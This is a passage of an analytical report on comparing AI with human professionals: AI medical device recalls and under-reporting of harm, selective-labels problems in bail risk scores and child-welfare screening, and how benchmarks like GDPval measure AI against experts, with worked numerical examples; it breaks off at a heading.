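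*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. The link between lacking a study and being recalled became weaker and quite uncertain after the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices.

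Recalls were also more common for devices that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than for standalone software (2.1%). Hardware adds parts that can break, and people can see when they break. The low recall rate for standalone software therefore does not prove that it reads scans accurately.

### How hospitals find human errors

Hospitals mostly learn of human errors from incident forms, reviews of patients' charts and malpractice claims. Incident forms have much the same weakness as device reports, because a busy nurse or doctor has to recognise a problem and decide to report it. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' incident systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients.

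In a 2011 study of 795 patient records from three American hospitals, Classen and colleagues compared several methods of detecting harm to patients. Together, the methods found 393 cases. Reviewers who searched the charts for warning signs, such as an order for an antidote, found 354 of them. An automated check of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reports contained four. Chart review therefore missed 10% of the known cases, and voluntary reports missed 99%. The true shares are higher, because none of these methods can find a mistake that left no trace.

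Malpractice claims are also a poor measure of harm. In a 1991 study of New York hospitals, Localio and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. These studies are old, and the first two include harm that nobody could have prevented, but they show that the choice of method can change a count of harm by a factor of ten or more.

A comparison of AI with clinicians can therefore be badly misleading if harm is counted differently for each. Suppose an AI system and a group of doctors harm patients equally often. If chart review finds 90% of the harm done by the doctors, and device reports capture 1% of the harm done by the AI, the AI will look 90 times safer. Using incident forms for both would be fairer but probably still favour the AI, because to report harm it caused, staff have to suspect the software as well as notice the harm.

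### What a lack of reports can prove

Makers and hospitals sometimes have no reported harm to disclose. For example, Penda's patient safety reports for the 20,589 visits in the AI group contained no case in which AI Consult's advice directly caused harm. If the reports would have caught every such case, the true rate was very probably below about one in 6,900 visits. If they would have caught only 14% of cases, the limit rises to about one in 960, and at 1% it rises to about one in 70. Penda actively reviewed adverse events during the study, so it probably caught a larger share than an ordinary hospital would, but nobody knows what that share was.

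Penda had also audited an earlier version of the tool. Its quality team judged the advice given in 100 randomly chosen visits and found nothing unsafe in the 99 with adequate notes. That result rules out only a rate of unsafe advice above about 3%, but the audit did not depend on anyone filing a report. If reports caught 1% of harm, 20,589 visits would set a limit only about half as high as the audit did with 99. A company that wants to show its product is safe would therefore learn more from checking a few thousand random cases than from waiting for complaints.

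### Reports as an early warning

Reports are much more useful for finding faults than for measuring safety. Even a trial of 100,000 patients can miss a rare failure, or one that occurs only with equipment the trial did not use. One clear report can reveal such a failure, even without figures on how often people use the device. Babic and colleagues describe two reports in which a system's alerts about patients' heart rates failed to reach the right hospital staff. Neither patient suffered severe harm, but the manufacturer had learned of a fault that could kill someone.

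Data from Ren and colleagues suggest that such signals deserve attention. The researchers looked for devices in MAUDE and in European safety notices, which manufacturers issue when they correct a fault. Eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both had been recalled, compared with 17% of those that appeared only in MAUDE and 2.7% of those in neither. The link is partly circular, because a manufacturer may issue a safety notice as part of a recall, and the researchers do not seem to have required the reports to predate the recalls. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source, so a regulator that relied on those sources alone would have had no warning about them.

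## Risk scores compared with judges

Many American courts use risk scores when deciding who should stay in jail before trial. The scores use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use them, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). It is hard to test whether scores predict better than judges because nobody can find out what detained defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. In simulations with New York data, an algorithm did much better than the city's judges. But in the first randomised trial in a working court, a simpler score did not improve decisions, and following it automatically would have led to more needless demands for bail money.

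### Outcomes that detention hides

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that judges' decisions determine which defendants' outcomes researchers can see, so those defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 700 and detains 300. Of those released, 70 miss court or are arrested again before trial, so the judge's failure rate is 10%. A court that followed a risk score would also release 700 people, but some of them would be different people.

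| Judge's decision | Decision under the score | People | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 600 | 50 |
| Release | Detain | 100 | 20 |
| Detain | Release | 100 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 200 | Unknown |

Following the score would prevent 20 of the judge's 70 failures, but it would also free 100 people whom the judge detained. The failure rate would be 7.1% (50 in 700) if none of those 100 failed, and 21.4% (150 in 700) if all of them did. It would be lower than the judge's only if fewer than 20 of them failed. The court's records cannot show how many would, or whether the judge was right to detain any of the 300. A hospital can often follow up patients whom doctors did not flag, but a court cannot observe what people in jail would have done if released.

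*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. D'Amour could check the algorithm against repayment records when it was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it was more lenient, because those loans were never made. All of the uncertainty comes from people whom the human refused and the algorithm would accept, who make up 10% of the defendants in the example.

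The two kinds of error also hurt different people. A bad loan loses the lender money, while a wrong refusal harms an applicant who would have repaid. In bail, the public sees the crimes of people a judge released, but not which detentions were unnecessary. Detaining more people can therefore improve the recorded failure rate of a judge or a score.

### Ways of filling the gap

The simplest remedy, called imputation, is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. In the example, of the 600 people whom both the judge and the score would release, 50 (8.3%) failed. If the 100 people whose outcomes are unknown failed at that rate, following the score would produce about 58 failures instead of 70.

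However, judges see things that the data omit. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, mentions expressions of remorse and gang tattoos. If the judge detained those 100 people because of real warning signs, perhaps 30 of them would have failed, and following the score would produce 80 failures. But judges also react to a defendant's manner or to their own tiredness, which may have little to do with risk. If that was the reason, imputation could be about right. Its accuracy depends on whether the judge's extra information is mostly useful or mostly noise, and this can't be determined from the court's data.

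Imputation also requires that some similar defendants were released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that in New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. An algorithm trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to such people from others. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating experts as correct wherever they nearly always make the same decision. That may help to train a useful algorithm, but it can't show whether the algorithm decides better than the experts, because it assumes that the experts were right in those cases, when they may share a prejudice.

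Another method, contraction, uses differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 108 of them fail. A researcher ranks the 900 by risk score and treats the 200 with the highest scores as detained. If 50 of those 200 failed, the remaining 700 include 58 failures. The stricter judge in the earlier example also released 700 defendants, and 70 of them failed, 12 more than under the score-based rule. The researcher observed every outcome used in the calculation.

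Contraction works only if both judges see similar defendants, which is plausible where courts assign cases at random. It also helps the score, because the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained in the calculation, even if the score rated them as safe. Mistakes the score might have made by releasing them are therefore not counted.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and set out what can be proved from the assignment of judges. Which judge a defendant gets changes the chance of release but should not otherwise change how the defendant behaves, so statisticians would call the assignment an instrumental variable.

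In the example, the lenient judge released 200 more people than the stricter one and had 38 more failures. Suppose that, among defendants who look alike in the data, being assigned the lenient judge changes the chance of release by an amount unrelated to their actual risk. Then the share of all defendants who would fail if released is 38 in 200, or 19%. That would be 190 in 1,000, so 82 of the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained would have failed. This assumption is strong and could easily be false, because the two judges may agree about the safest and the most dangerous defendants and differ only over those in between. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

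Without that assumption, a researcher can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. The lenient judge left only 100 outcomes unknown, so between 108 and 208 of the 1,000 defendants would fail if released. The stricter judge's record alone would give a range of 70 to 370. Bounds require few assumptions, but they may be too wide to show whether the score or the judge does better, as in the example where the score's failure rate could be from 7.1% to 21.4%.

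### The New York bail studies

The best-known comparison, published by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, used bail decisions in New York City. The city suited the comparison because judges there decide mainly on whether a defendant will return to court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call this an intrinsically difficult prediction even for experienced judges. The narrow question also makes the comparison fairer, because if judges were also trying to punish people or protect families, an algorithm that predicted only missed court dates could beat them at a task that was only part of theirs.

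Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on released defendants and used the random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges to fill in missing outcomes. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, they tried a range of assumptions about what those judges might have seen. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the algorithm could, in simulations, reduce failures by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. These are alternatives, since a court can use better predictions either to prevent failures or to release more people. For the judge in the earlier example, these reductions would mean about 53 failures instead of 70, or 174 people in jail instead of 300.

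The study calls these failures crime, but most of them are missed court dates. Some of the 24.7% fall in crime would therefore be fewer delayed hearings, so the benefit to public safety would be smaller than that figure suggests.

Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The extra people detained by strict judges came from all levels of predicted risk, though judges who ranked risk well would have detained the riskiest defendants first. Judges were most likely to release a high-risk person when the charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

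One defence of the judges is that they may have valued something the researchers overlooked, such as letting a defendant keep a job or stay with a family. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether employment or marital status could explain the result. They found that the algorithm's gains remained, and that it could achieve them while reducing racial disparities. But these checks cover only the values the researchers thought to test, and the simulation assumes that a court would always follow the algorithm.

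Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges care about. A judge who detains more people than an algorithm would may worry more about missed court dates, which is a preference rather than an error. But suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 40% of whom miss a court date, and detains another group in which no more than 30% could have missed one. Unless the judge has a reason other than risk to treat the groups differently, the two choices are inconsistent, however much the judge worries about missed court dates.

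Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that, by this kind of test, at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The others may predict well, or they may make mistakes that the data cannot reveal. Rambachan found that an algorithm would improve results if it replaced judges only where they made these systematic mistakes. If it replaced them in every decision, the result would depend on the relative weight a policymaker gives to failures and needless detention.

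Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend this work to fairness in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups and the gap in how it treats them. In some cases they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the unseen outcomes would have been. A regulator could then reject the existing algorithm without guessing what detained people would have done. They have not yet applied the method to real cases, so it provides no new evidence about judges.

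### When an arrest stands in for a crime

Researchers seldom know who committed a crime after release, only whom police arrested or courts convicted. Suppose 20% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime. Police catch half of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 10% and 5%, although the true rates are the same.

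A score trained on those records would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. If researchers then tested the score against later arrests, it would appear accurate, and a judge who correctly treated the two groups alike would appear less accurate. The error favours the score because its developers and testers used the same flawed measure. Judges can also be misled, since they read arrest records and may assume that a long one reflects only the defendant's behaviour.

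More data may not improve a risk score, despite the common belief that extra information can only help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives an example in which adding a defendant's address would make the score better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crimes.

The size of the error varies by offence, since police hear about some crimes far more often than others. Missed court dates are a better measure because the court records them, regardless of how many officers patrol a defendant's street. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that use them. This strengthens the New York result, although defendants can miss a court date because of transport problems as well as because they have fled.

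The most famous dispute over such errors concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose use in Broward County, Florida, was examined by the news organisation ProPublica. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), ProPublica found that the score's overall error rate was similar for black and white defendants, but that among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk disproportionately often.

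Both findings can be true at once. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, police later arrest 60% of those with a high score and 20% of those with a low one. A high score then means the same thing in both groups. If police arrest 450 people in the first group and 350 in the second, then 625 people in the first group and 375 in the second must have had high scores. Among those not later arrested, 45% of the first group had a high score, compared with 23% of the second. When recorded arrest rates differ, an imperfect score cannot equalise every kind of error.

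If heavier policing causes part of the difference in arrests, the first group is harmed twice, first by the extra arrests and then by the higher risk scores that result from them. ProPublica measured error rates only for the COMPAS score, so its results do not show whether judges without COMPAS would have treated black defendants better or worse.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, analysed a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses a defendant's age and eight or so facts about past and current charges, but not race or gender. It rates the risks of the defendant missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge can either demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature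 bond, which requires no payment in advance.

The judge saw the recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The researchers calculated it for every case, so they could see how often the judge's decision matched it.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Cases without the score shown | Cases with the score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
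| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge agreed with the score in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 76% after seeing it, but the decisions did not become significantly more accurate for any of the three risks.

Random assignment makes this comparison possible despite the missing outcomes because, apart from chance, the two groups contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose each group had 1,000 people, and the judge gave signature bonds to 630 well-behaved people without the score and 640 with it. Even without knowing the total number of needless bail demands, we can conclude that the judge made 10 fewer in the group with the score.

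The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds for that comparison. The bounds were narrow enough to be useful, probably because researchers can check the outcomes of most disagreements between the judge and the score. When deciding without seeing the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and their later behaviour is on record. The reverse happened in only 89 cases.

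The score's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. In the cases where the judge did not see the score, following it would have meant cash bail for 344 people instead of 238, including many more who would have behaved well without it. For violent crime, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. The researchers found no clear difference in how often the score and the judge erred by choosing a signature bond for somebody who then failed.

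Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the judge did better if one needless demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, the judge did better if a needless demand is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. Many people would say that a violent crime is ten times worse than needless bail, and at that weight the trial is inconclusive. The researchers tried weights from one hundredth to one hundred, and the data did not favour the score at any of them.

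The score's poor result may partly reflect where officials set its threshold. The formula reflects how much risk a county will tolerate, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer demands for bail. The New York simulations compared judges and the algorithm at matching rates of release or failure, which separates the quality of the ranking from the harshness of the threshold. The Dane County comparison tested the recommendation as the county had set it up, which is the right way to test the county's policy but gives weaker evidence on whether the score ranks people better than the judge does.

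Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and had a higher overall error rate. Llama 3 is now old, and a newer model might choose better. But any model given only a dozen facts about a person would lack whatever else the judge could see and hear in court.

The results cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, ahead of the final analysis. Cash bail is also different from jail. Some people pay it and go home, while others with signature bonds stay in custody because another authority wants them held.

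The researchers looked for cases in which showing the score would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with several high ratings, including the warning for violence. That rule would lower the error rate for new crimes by only about one percentage point.

### Lay people against COMPAS

Laboratory comparisons avoid missing outcomes by using past defendants whose later records are known. In 2018, Dressel and Farid recruited people online, showed them short descriptions of defendants, and asked who would reoffend. These untrained people predicted about as well as the COMPAS risk score. *Psychological AI* uses this result to criticise COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 undisclosed variables and which courts have consulted for more than a million defendants.

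Participants in the contest learned whether they were right immediately after each prediction, an advantage that judges lack. Lin, Jung and colleagues ran similar contests in 2020, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without immediate feedback. They conclude that people probably did well in the 2018 contest because of its design.

Feedback helps partly because it teaches people the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend. Suppose 100 of 1,000 defendants reoffend, and a participant predicts that 400 will. At least 300 of those predictions must be wrong. After a few dozen corrections, the participant will learn to predict reoffending less often and will make fewer mistakes, without getting any better at distinguishing defendants who will reoffend from those who won't. Somebody who predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right 90%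 of the time. As in cancer screening, the base rate can therefore affect whether people or risk scores are more accurate.

Judges get much worse feedback than participants in contests that provide it. They may hear about some of the people they release, perhaps months later, but they never learn what a detained person would have done. Contests between people and risk scores are more realistic in this respect when participants get no feedback.

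These contests also favour people by giving them a short list of relevant facts, while a judge has to pick those facts out of police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. But participants can't question a defendant, and most have never worked in a court. The contests show that an amateur given a short list of facts and quick corrections can be competitive with a commercial score, but not how a judge would compare.

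A review of six pretrial scores, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found them moderately accurate. Given one person who failed and one who didn't, the scores ranked the pair correctly 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the study, compared with 50% for guessing. Selective labels probably make these figures understate the scores' accuracy across all defendants, because judges have already detained some of the most obviously risky people, and the ones they released are harder to tell apart.

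### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Staff use a risk score to help decide which ones a social worker should investigate. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The labels are selective here too, because staff see the result of an investigation only if they order one.

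In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Some staff evidently used other information they had about the families.

That is good evidence that people can catch some of a machine's errors, but weaker evidence that they should overrule a score that is working properly. A wrong score caused by faulty data may conflict with the rest of the file, making it easier to notice than an ordinary mistaken prediction.

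A risk score can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) found cases that staff consistently treated as high risk but that models trained to predict removal from the home did not. A family with a history of drug abuse may need a visit even if the child can safely stay at home. The visit may also reduce the danger, so a case that staff handled well can be recorded as one without a removal. The decision to investigate would look like a false alarm if it were judged only by removals.

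Studies of courts suggest that overriding an algorithm's advice can improve judges' decisions or make them worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom did better than an algorithm when they departed from its advice. Those judges paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was not especially useful for predicting misconduct. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from a sentencing score's advice in ways that led to longer sentences for black defendants.

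### The case for scores and the case against

Support for risk scores comes partly from research much older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' judgments of individual cases (clinical prediction) with predictions made by a formula (statistical prediction). His book and later reviews by Dawes and by Grove found that formulas generally predicted at least as well as experts, and often better.

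One reason risk scores can outperform judges is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to copy judges' decisions, including their mistakes, and its choices still led to fewer failures than the judges' own. The model presumably kept the judges' general approach but lost some of their day-to-day variation. Judges may also use less of their information than they think. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

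However, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues point out that much of the research favouring formulas assumes the recorded outcome is exactly what the expert was trying to predict. This assumption is nearly true for missed court dates in New York, but much less true for child protection, or for sentencing, where judges also consider what punishment an offender deserves.

Results for one formula are also weak evidence about another. Most scores in use are fairly simple points systems built with older statistical methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one working example of more advanced machine learning in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The New York simulations therefore do little to support the scores that courts use, and the Dane County trial is poor evidence against the New York algorithm.

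Studies of places that have adopted risk scores are mildly encouraging. A review of 22 such studies found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. New Jersey has cut pretrial detention by 67% since it introduced a risk score as part of its 2017 reforms. Liu, Raji and colleagues caution that the effect of such scores is difficult to separate from that of wider reforms adopted at the same time. A state can also reduce its jail population without an algorithm by telling judges to release more people.

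The evidence shows that experience on the bench does not reliably make judges better than a formula at predicting who will miss court, but it does not justify basing the whole decision on a score. Rambachan's results better support a limited use, in which an algorithm replaces the judge's decision only where judges make systematic mistakes, such as releasing high-risk people because the current charge is minor. If the algorithm only gives advice, the benefit will depend on whether judges follow it. In Dane County, the judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations.

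## General-purpose AI compared with professionals

Language models such as ChatGPT can draft contracts, build spreadsheets and write software, so developers compare them with professionals in dozens of occupations. Police record crashes and courts record missed hearings, but nobody keeps a similar record of mistakes by accountants or editors. Researchers create one by giving people and AI systems the same tasks and grading the results.

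The results vary widely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the model's work on a test called GDPval was rated at least as good as an experienced professional's in 84.9% of comparisons. Seven months later, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Both results can be true, because the tests differ in their tasks, the people they use for comparison and what they count as failure.

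### Building a human baseline

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To get a human baseline, researchers recruit people to do the same tasks, and the pay, time, tools and practice these people get affect their scores. Participants on a flat fee may rush. A lawyer without a legal database will miss cases that would be easy to find at the office. People who have never seen the answer format will make some mistakes that a practice round would prevent. Meanwhile, the AI's developers may have spent weeks refining its instructions.

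Extra attempts can matter even more. Suppose an AI system solves a kind of problem half the time. If it gets four independent attempts and someone can recognise a right answer, it will succeed 94% of the time, compared with 50% for an equally able person who gets one attempt.

Readers often can't check for such differences. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 48 of those didn't state a time limit, so readers can't tell whether people had ten seconds per question or ten minutes.

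McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list what a company should disclose when it tests a model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Much of the list applies to any benchmark. A report should describe who the human participants were, how the researchers recruited them, how well they scored, how their test differed from the AI's, and what the researchers did to get the participants' best performance. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2025) on the common fault of claiming that a model scored "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports with the list and found noticeable gaps.

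### Average participants, top experts and teams

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) show in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that an average participant's score can be misleading. They paid 117 people recruited online $15 an hour to answer questions from nine benchmarks about social situations, morality and humour. Participants' answers matched the benchmarks' official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they matched 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

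Many of these "failures" were probably errors in the answer key. The key classed the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A model that had learned the official answers could score 90% and seem to outperform people while disagreeing with most of them. Participants also answered with sliders instead of choosing one option, so their score might have differed somewhat in the benchmarks' usual format.

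Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for *TasteVal* and compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried out the experiments. The model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

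Taking the experts' best attempt sets a high bar. If each of three experts has a 30% chance of reaching a certain standard, the chance that at least one will is 66%. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model can choose experiments well. It does not show that the model can do a researcher's whole job, which includes deciding what is worth studying, and using computing power efficiently does not necessarily save time or salaries.

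In many workplaces, the relevant comparison is between AI and a team. Suppose a professional makes a serious error in 10% of reports, and a supervisor catches 60% of those errors. Clients would then receive serious errors in 4% of reports. An AI system with a 6% error rate would do better than the professional alone but worse than the professional and supervisor together. AI systems can also work in teams. One setting of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) coordinates four AI agents by default, which raised the model's score on a web research test from 90.4% to 92.2%.

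Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should more often test teams that combine people and AI, because a contest between a person and a machine measures something different. They cite a study in which people working with AI appraised medical evidence more accurately than either did alone, and another in which adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination and trust. Separate scores for people and AI therefore can't predict how well they will work together. In the medical study NOHARM, for instance, doctors often left out good suggestions from the AI.

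### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built its test of professional work. OpenAI chose 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy and recruited people who worked in them. The recruits had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. They supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The comparisons use 220 of these tasks, which take a professional almost seven hours on average.

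Another professional from the same occupation then sees the request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the AI and one by a person, and decides which is better or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. For the main results in the 2025 paper, each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt. The score covers all the attempts, so the model gained no advantage from having several.

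The grading is careful but partly subjective. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name. Nobody has measured whether these clues raised or lowered the models' scores.

Experienced professionals are a demanding baseline, but the tasks suit AI. Each request contains all the necessary background, whereas employees often have to work out what a client wants and where to find the data. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. The test also leaves out manual work, conversations with colleagues, specialised company software and knowledge that people pick up on the job, so a high score reflects performance on only part of most jobs.

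Other studies select tasks in AI's favour more directly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI but includes only tasks on which a language model was expected to save more than 10% of a worker's time. This is sensible for studying tasks that companies might automate, but the results can't be applied to everything a worker does.

### Wins, ties and changing graders

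Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. In the 2025 paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Fortune reported a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December, and GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in April 2026. All these figures count a tie as a success for the AI, which can hide a large difference between models. Here are two invented ones, each compared with professionals 100 times:

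| Model | AI better | Tie | Professional better | AI "wins or ties" | Professional "wins or ties" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 15 | 15 | 85% | 30% |
| B | 15 | 70 | 15 | 85% | 85% |

Model A is clearly better than the professionals, while model B is no better or worse. OpenAI's April table gives only the combined figure, so readers can't tell which of the two GPT-5.5 resembles. Either model's results would support the claim that its work is usually good enough to compete with a professional's, but only model A's would support the claim that it usually outperforms professionals.

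By July 2026 OpenAI was reporting results from a different test, GDPval-AA, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the test uses GDPval's tasks but ranks models with Elo ratings, as used in chess, based on blind comparisons between pieces of work. Artificial Analysis now fixes the scale by giving an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a later model, has no GDPval or GDPval-AA score in its tables. As models improve, developers have more reason to compare them with each other, but a higher rating is then weaker evidence of how they compare with people.

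An earlier version of the scale put human experts' work at about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. If human work is rated at that level, the July ratings imply that GPT-5.5, at 1494, would beat a professional about 94% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 962, about 45% of the time (with a tie counted as half a win). OpenAI's April scores for the same two models were 84.9% and 67.3%. The gap between the models is nearly three times as large in the July ratings as in OpenAI's scores. The models also had different tools in the two versions of the test, so the grading may not explain all of the change, but a model's score against professionals depends on how the test is run.

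### Rare errors and large ones

A win rate counts a report that loses because of clumsy formatting the same as one that recommends fraud. To find out how bad the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. These professionals rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category that covered mistakes such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. They thought another 23% was better than the person's work.

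GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. This means at most about 18% of all its work was unfit for use and about 2% was catastrophic. But the ratings covered only the AI's losing work. Omitting any unfit work by professionals makes the AI look worse by comparison, while omitting any serious errors that graders missed in its winning reports makes it look better.

If 3% of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic too, it would make about 45 catastrophic errors in 10,000 tasks, but nobody has published that share. A company could save money on the other 9,955 tasks and still lose money overall if a single error led to a lawsuit. GDPval does not measure how often professionals make errors that bad, so it cannot show whether the AI is riskier than the company's staff.

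Checking for such errors uses up much of the time that AI saves. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review its work. If the expert then redid every task that the AI did not win, the average time would be:

4.5 minutes for the AI + 109 minutes for review + 0.61 × 404 minutes to redo the work ≈ 360 minutes

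That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the success rate were 84.9% and the AI's and reviewer's times stayed the same, the process would be about 2.3 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this method leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It also leaves out the time companies spend reviewing their employees' work.

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured the size of errors directly. They used a 2016 contest in which teams of statisticians with PhDs wrote programs to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The teams worked from written instructions without seeing the data. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answers. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 separate programs.

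Three of the model's 20 programs failed to run. Eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human entries, though none matched the best. Five were badly wrong, with typical errors ranging from about 3 standard deviations to more than 100 billion in the two worst cases. In this field, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. Scoring the model only by its share of competitive programs would give it 40% and hide the further quarter that produced absurd answers.

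The study counts the AI's failures more strictly than the statisticians'. It records all 20 of the model's programs, including the three that crashed, but each human team chose what to enter, and any broken drafts it discarded were not recorded. People who enter a contest in their own specialty are also probably better at it than most statisticians. And two of the human entries gave margins of error so wide that they were nearly useless. Even so, discarded drafts can't explain why a quarter of the programs that Codex presented as finished were so far off.

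Anyone who looked at the output would reject an error of 100 billion standard deviations, while a moderate error might reach a client. Perrett and colleagues reply that people don't always check. So the size of an error is a poor guide to how much harm it will do unless you also know who will look at the result.

### Epoch AI's own work

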